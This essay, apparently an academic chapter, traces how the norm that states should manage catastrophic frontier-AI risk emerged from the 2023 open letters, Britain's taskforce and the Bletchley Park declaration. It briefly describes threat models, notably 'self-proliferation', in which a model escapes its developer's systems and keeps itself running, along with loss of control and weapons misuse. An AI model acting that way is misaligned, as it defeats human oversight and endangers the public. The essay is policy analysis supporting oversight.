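# The Norm That States Should Manage Catastrophic Risks from Frontier AI: Its Rise and Stalling Across the AI Summits

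## The norm and how international norms grow or fade

In 2023 some governments began to say that states have a duty to manage the gravest dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They put this in a joint declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in England that November and took it further in Seoul six months later. The next two summits, in Paris and New Delhi, covered the subject much less, but by December 2026 it had returned to government agendas, largely outside the summits. Scholars of international relations call such a shared duty a norm. Since the late 1980s they have studied how norms spread among states and, more recently, how they weaken.

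### The catastrophic-risk norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition of a norm: "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The key word is "appropriate", because a norm carries a moral judgement, unlike the many rules that only coordinate people. Those who break a norm therefore meet disapproval and usually feel they have to explain themselves.

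The norm holds that states should identify and manage catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and cooperate in doing so. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Catastrophic risk" means the possibility of harm on a very large scale, for example from mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or loss of human control over AI. States owe this duty to their own populations, who would suffer the harm, and to other states, because an engineered pathogen or an AI system outside anyone's control would not stay in the country it came from. Under the norm, governments should find out what these models can do, act on what they find, share that knowledge with other governments and coordinate with them. The norm does not specify the means, so a testing body, a licensing law and a treaty could all count as compliance.

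The norm is much narrower than the AI ethics principles that governments were already endorsing before 2023, such as the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Those principles apply to everyone who builds or uses AI, including a bank with a credit-scoring program, and cover fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. A government could take fairness and privacy seriously without ever checking whether a new model helps people make nerve agents. The norm also differs from a company's safety policy, which is a firm's promise about its own models. The firm can rewrite that policy, and it does not bind competitors. The norm concerns what governments do, including when a company's policy is weak or missing. The two overlap when governments ask companies to adopt such policies, as they did at the Seoul summit.

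There were practical reasons for singling out frontier models. Unlike drugs and aircraft, a general-purpose model has no natural regulator, because people can use the same system to write software, answer medical questions and discuss virology. New abilities tend to appear first in the most capable models, and developers often discover them only after training. Few companies can afford to build such models, so a government can watch them without supervising every use of AI in the economy. The category is awkward, though, because the frontier moves. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026, but whatever dangerous knowledge it contained is just as dangerous and far easier to obtain. Some governments and campaigners also object to giving frontier risks priority, since this can push present harms such as discrimination or lost jobs down the agenda.

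Norms can't be observed directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications that states give for their actions. In the 1990s, for example, the United States went on using land mines in South Korea but kept explaining why it had to, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. Finnemore and Sikkink also keep the strength of a norm separate from how well states behave, because otherwise scholars could not ask whether the norm affects behaviour. For AI, this means that a state that refuses to sign a declaration and gives reasons provides more evidence about the norm than one that signs without further comment, and that silence is the hardest evidence to interpret.

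### Emergence, cascade, internalization

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life cycle of a successful norm in three stages, each driven by different people for different reasons. Their main examples are women's suffrage and the laws of war.

A norm's emergence starts with norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations who work to persuade others to accept it. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The rule that armies treat medics and the wounded as neutral is largely due to his efforts. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people's motives without empathy, altruism and belief in the idea itself. Much of their persuasion consists of framing a problem so that others recognise it as one. Dunant's circle had to convince commanders that captured doctors were not spoils of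 war. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little headway until they called it mutilation and tied it to violence against women, which was already an established human rights cause. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from and, eventually, the support of governments. Most norms have to enter specific international rules or bodies before they spread widely, because these define what counts as a violation, though women's suffrage spread without them.

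A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from the next stage, and Finnemore and Sikkink observe that it rarely comes before about a third of the states in the system have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that then existed. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel mines reached 60 states in May 1997, again about a third, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 states as having joined the Ottawa treaty by that December. A third of today's 193 United Nations members is about 64.

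Which states adopt a norm also matters. A critical state is one whose absence compromises the norm's goal. A country that neither made nor used mines could not be critical to banning them, but France and Britain, both producers, could. Their decision to back the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the rush of states to join. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without unanimous support, as the mine ban did without the United States. The absence of the United States or China would do more damage to a norm on frontier AI, because nearly all the leading developers work in those two countries. Even a hundred other signatories would have few of these developers under their jurisdiction.

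After the tipping point, a norm enters a cascade, in which states adopt it quickly, largely because other states have. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without any domestic campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink call the mechanism socialization. Governments, international organisations and campaign networks praise states that join and embarrass those that hold out, sometimes adding material rewards or sanctions. States give way because they want legitimacy at home and abroad, and because they want to belong and be well regarded. The Seoul case examines whether the endorsements of 2023 and 2024 amounted to a cascade.

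In the final stage, a norm is internalized. It becomes part of law, bureaucracy and professional habit, and people stop debating it, much as few now ask whether women should vote. Professional training contributes much to this process because it teaches people values as well as knowledge, and officials bring those values to the agencies that employ them. A government body whose staff test models for dangerous capabilities is therefore one place where the norm on frontier AI risk could be internalized.

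Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses about which norms get that far, and the catastrophic-risk norm fits them only partly. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people do well, particularly when the chain from cause to harm is short. Mass casualties are bodily harm, but in 2023 the chain from training a model to a disaster was long and partly conjectural. Clear and specific norms do better than vague ones, and a duty to "manage" risk is vague. Wars and economic crises can discredit old ideas and open the way for new ones, so a shock may win support for the norm that argument could not.

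The model has acknowledged limits. It does not explain why norms tip, and many emerging norms never do. The temperance campaign failed to reach that point, although many of the same people organised the campaigns over slavery and suffrage. The one-third figure is also hard to apply to AI. The states counted for suffrage had changed their electorates, and those counted for landmines had backed a binding ban on a weapon. Signing a summit communiqué requires a state neither to pass a new law nor to give anything up, so the same number of states represents much less commitment.

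### How norms weaken

Finnemore and Sikkink say little about what happens to a norm after it has spread. Later scholars have studied this but disagree about how to tell when a norm is weakening.

*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) argues that whether open argument over a norm is a sign of decline depends on what the argument is about. In a dispute over application ("applicatory contestation"), states disagree about whether the norm covers a particular situation and what it requires there. In a dispute over validity ("justificatory contestation"), they disagree about whether the norm should bind anyone at all. Application disputes are routine, since nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, and they often leave the rule clearer. Validity disputes threaten the sense of obligation that supports the norm. Once that is lost, violations multiply and, more tellingly,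 other states stop calling them violations.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example of a healthy norm is the responsibility to protect. UN members agreed in 2005 that each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that others must step in if it manifestly fails. States then disagreed over Darfur, Libya and Syria, but hardly any denied the responsibility itself. Another dispute, over Myanmar's refusal of foreign aid after a tropical storm in 2008, helped settle that the norm does not ordinarily cover natural disasters. Their example of an unhealthy norm is the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. For years Japan worked hard to present its hunts as lawful science, which implicitly accepted the ban. During the 1990s the whaling states, and later several Caribbean and African governments, began to attack the ban itself, partly on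 the grounds that Western countries were dictating what others may eat. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame the aggressive tactics of anti-whaling campaigners, which produced a backlash, and the lack of any body that could rule on disputes over how the ban applied. Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

They also expect application disputes to be most frequent where a norm is abstract and where it requires action instead of forbidding it. The catastrophic-risk norm is abstract and requires action. Two governments can agree that states must manage catastrophic risk and still disagree about whether current models pose any, or whether voluntary testing is enough. On this view, such disputes are compatible with a sound norm. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) later added that norms stay robust through application disputes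 as long as the disputes do not become permanent.

Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, thinks the distinction is too neat. This objection is important for a norm this young because new norms grow by precedent, with each accepted application making the next one harder to refuse. An opponent can therefore keep the norm weak indefinitely by resisting every attempt to apply it, without disputing the principle. Bloomfield calls those who defend an entrenched status quo "norm antipreneurs" and places milder roles between them and the entrepreneurs, who advocate change: the "creative resister", who is closer to the antipreneurs, and the "competitor entrepreneur", who is closer to the entrepreneurs.

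Antipreneurs start with an advantage because they have two chances to block a new norm. They can deny that there is a problem, most simply by calling the warnings alarmist, and if that fails they can criticize the proposed remedy. Most people stick with existing arrangements until those arrangements fail badly. Institutional vetoes and supermajority rules also make change harder, and opponents can reopen a settled debate, move it to a friendlier committee or withhold money. When UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon sought to establish and fund an adviser on the responsibility to protect in 2007, resistance in the budget committee delayed the changes until 2010. In AI, the status quo in 2023 was that companies decided for themselves what to build and release. Anyone content with that could endorse the norm in general terms while opposing each measure to implement it.

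Panke and Petersohn (2016) argue in *Norm challenges and norm death* that norms can die outright under particular conditions. Their six case studies suggest that when challengers are stronger than defenders, a precise norm in a changing environment gets abolished because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in a stable environment survives with a narrower scope. The catastrophic-risk norm is vague and its environment is changing very fast, so it fits neither pattern neatly.

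In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including those against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. They found that the norms had become obsolete, been replaced by others or changed form. They argue that norms survive even widespread violation because each is embedded in a larger structure of related norms, and that norms that seem to be fading sometimes reappear in modified form. This is some reason not to declare a norm finished after two disappointing summits. It is less reassuring for AI than for torture or war, where the related norms are old and closely connected. The catastrophic-risk norm can draw on rules about weapons of mass destruction and the general duty of states to protect their people, but in 2023 it had almost no structure of its own.

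### Reversal, dormancy and shallow adoption

From this literature come three possible readings of what happened to the catastrophic-risk norm after 2024.

Reversal happens when former supporters reject a norm as invalid, dismantle the arrangements that supported it and adopt a rival norm. A government's loss of interest does not by itself count as reversal.

A norm is dormant when summit declarations no longer mention it but nobody has repudiated it, its institutions survive, and states can revive it. It may still shape an agency's daily work.

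Shallow adoption means that states endorsed the norm in words but gave up little and did not change what they did. Finnemore and Sikkink's account of the cascade suggests how this could happen, since a government that signs in order to belong does not necessarily have a motive to comply. This reading concerns how deep the commitment was at the start, while the other two concern what happened to it later. The three readings can overlap, and different states may fit different ones. Telling them apart requires evidence from laws, budgets and the behaviour of agencies as well as from declarations.

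The prohibition of torture in the United States shows how a norm can decline and partly recover. Before 2001 it looked about as secure as norms get. After September 11, senior figures in the Bush administration presented torture as a necessary tool of the war on terror. McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, calls them "norm revisionists" and describes the result as a crisis of legitimacy, in which Americans widely came to see torturing enemies as acceptable. *How Norms Die* (2014) argues that such norms draw their strength from fairly insulated groups of professionals who expect to act consistently over time. In a democracy, public panic combined with appeals to an overriding public interest can sweep those professionals' objections aside. In 2009 President Obama, in one of his first official acts, moved to prohibit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of detainees, which *How Norms Die* describes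 as arguably a resuscitation of the norm.

The episode is better described as dormancy, though it has elements of reversal. The administration narrowed the definition of torture but never openly renounced the ban, the United States remained party to the UN convention against torture, and a later president was able to restore the old standard by order. The recovery was still fragile, because it depended on a presidential order and another president could let the norm lapse. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding.

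### The summits

Most of the public record of the catastrophic-risk norm comes from four international meetings:

- November 2023, Bletchley Park: AI Safety Summit, hosted by the United Kingdom.
- May 2024, Seoul: AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom.
- February 2025, Paris: AI Action Summit, hosted by France with India as co-chair.
- February 2026, New Delhi: AI Impact Summit, hosted by India.

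## The 2023 open letters: how catastrophic risk reached governments

People were warning about catastrophic AI risk long before 2023, but governments mostly did not act on the warnings. In Britain, the physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject the same year. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how legislators spent the following years on bias, manipulation and data protection. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 but concluded that AI's real risks were "far more mundane". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed at the time. In 2023 the British government changed its position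 within about two months.

### From a pause to a priority

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, published the first of the year's two open letters on 29 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

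In a less famous paragraph, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on policymakers to create new regulatory authorities, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, set up auditing and certification, establish liability for harm, and fund technical safety research.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on the day of release, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, also signed, as did the British technology investor Ian Hogarth. The total eventually reached 31,810. No leading developer paused. A pause required rival companies to stop immediately and together, in a way each could verify, and nobody had the authority or the means to arrange that. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the Conservative MP Damian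 Collins cited the letter in Parliament while arguing that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement contains no measure, deadline or named actor, but its comparison implies that states should act, because people already expect them to deal with pandemics and nuclear weapons. The campaigners against female genital mutilation whom Finnemore and Sikkink describe had gained ground in a similar way, by attaching a new cause to an established one. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote more directly that industry and governments around the world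 had to confront the risk with the same level of effort that had gone into nuclear dangers. In March governments had been asked to act only if companies failed to, but by the end of May the demand was directed mainly at governments.

The organisers wanted the one-sentence statement to create "common knowledge", so that experts who worried in private would learn how many others did too. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post that announced the release, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions a politician can hold in public without looking eccentric. The signatories suited that purpose. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI who had just left Google to speak freely, as well as a US congressman and a former president of Estonia. Academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also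 signed, which gave the warning some support in China, a critical state for this norm.

The heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, did not sign the March letter but did sign the May statement. Meta's leaders signed neither. Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the Center for AI Safety had convinced major industry figures to go public with their concerns, which suggests that they already held them. OpenAI's remark about independent review also suggests this. But the March letter would have stopped the three laboratories' next training runs, while the May statement required nothing of their leaders and associated them with responsible concern just as governments were deciding whom to consult. Their signatures are equally consistent with sincere worry, commercial prudence,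 or both.

### The route into government

The British government published its white paper on AI regulation in the same week as the March letter. Ministers wanted existing regulators to supervise uses of AI and thought it "premature" to act on large general-purpose models. On 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, using another name for these models. Its job was to build "sovereign" national capability and speed up adoption, and ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public-service procurement. They also promised to make Britain a standard bearer for AI safety, but they mostly presented safety as a way to win the trust that adoption required.

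A month later, on 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The UK government's joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. In 2018 the Lords committee had proposed a London summit, but on the ethics of AI.

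Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before meeting President Biden at the White House. The UK government's press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* refers to the previous week's warning from "dozens of leading experts" and justifies acting on the grounds that "we have a global duty to ensure this technology is developed and adopted safely". This is an early case of a government using the catastrophic-risk norm to justify its actions. The press release also covers the AI sector's £3.7 billion contribution to the economy, the agility that came with leaving the European Union, new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Palantir's choice of Britain for its European AI headquarters.

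Eleven days later ministers put Hogarth, a signatory of the March letter, in charge of the taskforce, and on 7 September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its *first progress report* (2023), Hogarth described its mission as building a team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". When he arrived in June, the department employed one researcher with frontier experience. By September it had recruited from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety organisations, and the leading companies had promised access to their models. Bengio, who had signed both texts, joined the advisory board alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The Center for AI Safety became a partner.

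The new name reflected a vocabulary that a fairly small group of researchers had developed that spring and summer. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) loosely defined the frontier as models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones and differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They also gave a rough scale for "extreme", such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed testing whether a model could cause such harm and, separately, whether it was inclined to. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities runs from cyber-offence and weapons acquisition to "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its developer's systems and keeps itself running elsewhere. Officials could do little with a general risk of extinction, but specific capabilities gave them something to test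 for, such as whether a model helps with a cyberattack.

In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) added a programme for governments in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They expected self-regulation to fall short and called for bodies to set safety standards, for developers to register and report their work so that regulators could see it, and for some means of enforcement, possibly licences. British officials had already written of "frontier systems" in the June announcement, and the paper gave them a fairly complete idea of how to regulate them.

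Both papers had co-authors from the companies that such rules would bind, as well as from universities and policy institutes, and several of them later advised or joined governments. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the first paper, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Jade Leung, who was at OpenAI and contributed to both, is now chief technology officer of the taskforce's successor and an adviser to the prime minister, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

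The United States took up the same agenda on 21 July, when the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits the companies to testing new models for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, for cyber capabilities and for the ability to copy themselves. They would also protect unreleased models from theft, share information about dangers with governments and one another, label AI-generated images and sound, and study bias and privacy. The commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than anything then on the market. Companies would therefore keep building models more powerful than GPT-4, which the March signatories had wanted to prevent, and would test them during development.

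The administration described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* identified two large gaps: the companies had not said how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or when they would make one available for anyone to download. Five days after the announcement, four of the seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Eight more companies accepted the commitments in September. *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, others to manage AI risks* lists the twenty governments the White House had also consulted, which included all four future summit hosts but not China.

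### Did the letters cause the change?

The summit announcement came eight days after the May statement and referred to it. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers that June as being in "a state of panic". But planning for the summit probably began before the statement, since governments rarely conceive and approve an international summit in eight days. Downing Street had also endorsed the phrase "existential threats" six days before the statement appeared, and the three executives took part in both the statement and the Downing Street meeting. The statement is better understood as the public part of an effort already under way in private. It gave Sunak a reason for the summit that voters could understand and that famous people supported.

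The March letter's main demand failed, and the April taskforce did not reflect it. The letter's secondary demands fared better. By the autumn, Britain was funding safety research inside government, and an executive order from President Biden required developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs. But Anderljung and colleagues had proposed much the same reporting in the meantime, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

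The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, followed by GPT-4, is the most obvious rival explanation. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and without it few ministers would have read an open letter about AI. It explains why governments paid attention to AI, but it doesn't explain well why they paid attention to catastrophic risk. The British white paper came four months after ChatGPT, mentioned the new models and still declined to act on them. In June 2023 the European Parliament responded to the same products by writing transparency duties for general-purpose systems into its draft AI Act. People had to interpret the new products as evidence of catastrophic danger, and researchers did much of the interpreting. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) is consistent with this, though it covers only the Swedish press. It found that academics, more than politicians, led the media debate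 after ChatGPT.

Company interests explain other parts of what happened. Three executives pressed for a summit, their employees helped to write the papers, and the first concrete result in Washington was a set of promises that the companies found acceptable. Commercial motives do not explain the involvement of Hinton, Bengio or the many academics who signed. They also do not easily explain why executives would tell the public that their products might cause extinction, since that invites regulation. They seem to have mattered most in how governments responded. The options in 2023 included a moratorium, licences and voluntary testing, and governments began with voluntary testing, which companies minded least.

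Britain also had its own ambition. Sunak said in June that it should become "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". After Brexit the country had no vote on EU rules, and it had far less leverage over AI companies than the United States, but it could convene others. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the government's aim as a distinct dialogue that could rise above commercial and strategic rivalry, and expresses doubt that Britain could long act as an independent arbiter when its interests are so close to America's. Britain's ambition and limited leverage explain the summit's location and format. They may also partly explain its subject, because the EU was already well ahead on general AI law and no government had yet taken the lead on catastrophic risk.

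The most useful evidence is how the taskforce changed between April and September. Its purpose moved from AI adoption to evaluating danger, and people involved in the letters and papers came to run and advise it, even though its £100 million in funding, the prime minister, ChatGPT's fame and Britain's desire for a global role all stayed the same. This is good evidence that a network of researchers, campaigners and company heads had influence, but weaker evidence that the two documents alone did, since Hinton's resignation, the G7 meeting in Hiroshima and the Downing Street meeting all fell in the same few months.

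Many motives led governments to support the norm in 2023, which matters for how durable that support was. A government that hosts a summit partly to find a role for itself and partly to attract AI companies can drop catastrophic risk when either goal seems to require something else.

### The objections

Many critics complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, reported just before the summit that the event had attracted criticism for its narrow guest list and its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Others attacked the term "frontier AI" for directing effort towards speculative dangers. The complaint continued in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but argues that the schools of thought behind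 them receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

Hendrycks had tried to preempt the distraction argument in the May press release by calling it crucial to address the harms that people already felt, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should deal urgently with the risks of current systems. Such assurances are easy to give, and the White House commitments are better evidence because they covered discrimination and privacy in the same document as bioweapons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the distraction argument premise by premise and questions whether talk of existential risk causes the effects that critics attribute to it. Technology executives are prominent in AI policy, for example, but they are far from the only voices, and companies in profitable markets seek influence whatever the topic. The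 objection is strongest against the summit, which had two days and a short agenda, whereas a government department can work on several problems at once.

A second group of critics thought that the warnings served the people who issued them. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to leading AI companies, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon argued that a focus on apocalypse could draw attention from other worries and benefit those companies. Licences, for instance, are easier for a rich company to obtain than for a small one or an open-source project, and some critics feared that frontier regulation would concentrate power. Defenders could reply that a rule confined to a handful of the most expensive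 models would exempt nearly all small companies. They could also cite Hinton's resignation as evidence that not every warning was self-interested. The funding and motives behind a claim are good reasons to examine it closely, but not evidence enough to reject it.

The objection about evidence was harder to answer. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an unprecedented level of international concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the leading arguments for existential risk from AI have all met serious challenges. Supporters conceded much of this in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. They argued that dangerous abilities can arrive without warning, so a regulator who waits for proof may act too late. They pointed to some concrete signs,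 such as a drug-discovery program that had proposed over 40,000 toxic molecules when researchers asked it to. Shevlane and colleagues cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey measures worry among experts, which falls short of evidence of danger. On the whole, the case was reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks but much weaker for extinction.

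Hogarth's taskforce was in effect a response to this objection. If nobody outside the companies knew what the models could do, the state should hire people to find out. Hogarth wrote in September that otherwise companies risked "marking their own homework", and Sunak used the same image in a speech on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. By then the prime minister was also using the language of the May statement. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reported his warning that humanity could lose control of AI completely to a superintelligence, and that this could lead to extinction. In the same speech Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how it could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The government was treating the lack of evidence as a reason both to test the models and to delay legislation.

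## Bletchley Park, November 2023: the first declaration

The summit Sunak had announced in June took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the opportunities and dangers of AI. A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. That week, the British and American governments also announced institutes to work on testing.

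### A narrow agenda and a small guest list

British officials had decided what the summit would cover by late September. The UK government's guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused on misuse, such as a model helping someone to carry out a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. Officials accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and displace workers, but they thought national governments and existing bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were better placed to deal with those problems.

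About 150 people attended, a small number for a meeting with global ambitions. Officials had planned for about 100, from countries, companies, universities and civil society groups "who have already done thinking in this area". That criterion favoured the researchers and companies whose vocabulary the government had just adopted, and would have been harder for a trade union or a government new to the subject to meet. Weeks before the event, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to look beyond frontier AI.

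The invitation to China caused the most controversy. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed it in September, a week after news broke that a Conservative parliamentary researcher had been arrested on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. As HuffPost UK reported, Cleverly argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. On 26 October Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes her main argument, that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed". Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, replied the same day that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

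Truss's objection would have been stronger against a treaty, since the declaration contained very little that China could have broken. In his argument, Sunak treated China as what Finnemore and Sikkink call a critical state, but he also had other reasons to want China there. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that several G7 leaders were expected to stay away and that a Chinese delegation would help Britain assert its role in AI governance.

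China's attendance was uncertain until the last days before the summit. The United States had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips. A day later, according to Chatham House, President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for international collaboration and opposed "unilateral coercive measures", apparently referring to the American controls. China sent a delegation and signed the declaration, but took part only on the first day. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported for the Associated Press that Britain had reserved the second day mainly for a small group of countries "with shared values".

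### What the text says

The UK government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), turns to frontier AI only in its fourth paragraph. The first three cover AI's benefits, its growing use in housing, education, health and justice, and the need to address bias, privacy, transparency and deceptive content. The signatories call all these issues "critically important". The declaration therefore included harms that the organisers had assigned to other forums, and a government that cared more about discrimination than about bioweapons could sign without accepting Britain's priorities.

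The declaration's fourth paragraph defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is close to the wording Shevlane and colleagues had used that spring, and British officials acknowledged that they had built on definitions from civil society and companies. The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, the category grows every year and now includes many cheap, ordinary models. If it refers to whenever the declaration is read, the category covers only the newest systems, and older models drop out of it without becoming any safer. The definition also includes narrow systems with dangerous abilities, so it would cover something like the drug-discovery program that proposed thousands of toxic molecules.

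The declaration mentions catastrophe once: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories trace this potential to the models' "most significant capabilities". They do not use the words "extinction" or "existential", although Sunak had read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction aloud at the Royal Society a week earlier. The weaker wording was probably easier for 28 governments to accept, and it was easier to defend on the evidence then available.

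The signatories name two sources of danger, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they add that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. They say the problem is partly that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. The reference to control is more surprising than the one to misuse, because governments had long worried about weapons in the wrong hands but had much less experience of worrying that a machine might not do what its makers intended.

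As for what they will do, the signatories "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Their agenda has two parts:

- They will identify the risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding, which they will keep up to date as capabilities increase.
- Each will build its own risk-based policies, including more transparency from developers, ways to evaluate models, tools for safety testing, and expertise within government.

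They also promise to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They say developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems and encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities.

Measured against the full norm, the declaration is firmest on finding out what models can do and sharing the results, and weakest on acting. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times. The signatories twice make their policies depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and they recognise that their approaches may differ. They agree that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The text contains no deadline, no danger threshold, no duty to report on progress and no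 body to check it. It would have been hard to accuse a government of breaking its word if it went to the next summit, helped with the research and placed no requirements on its companies.

### Who signed

The 28 countries came from every inhabited continent:

- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.
- The Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States.
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
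- Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
- The Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The European Union signed as well, and New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Russia is not on the list.

The 28 countries that signed were about one in seven UN members, less than half of the one-third share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a tipping point. The group's composition was more impressive than its size, since it included the United States, China and France, the home of Mistral, one of the few European companies trying to build leading models. CSIS described the declaration as a "statement of intent" and thought that China's participation established a common language for discussing shared interests.

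### The smaller agreement on testing

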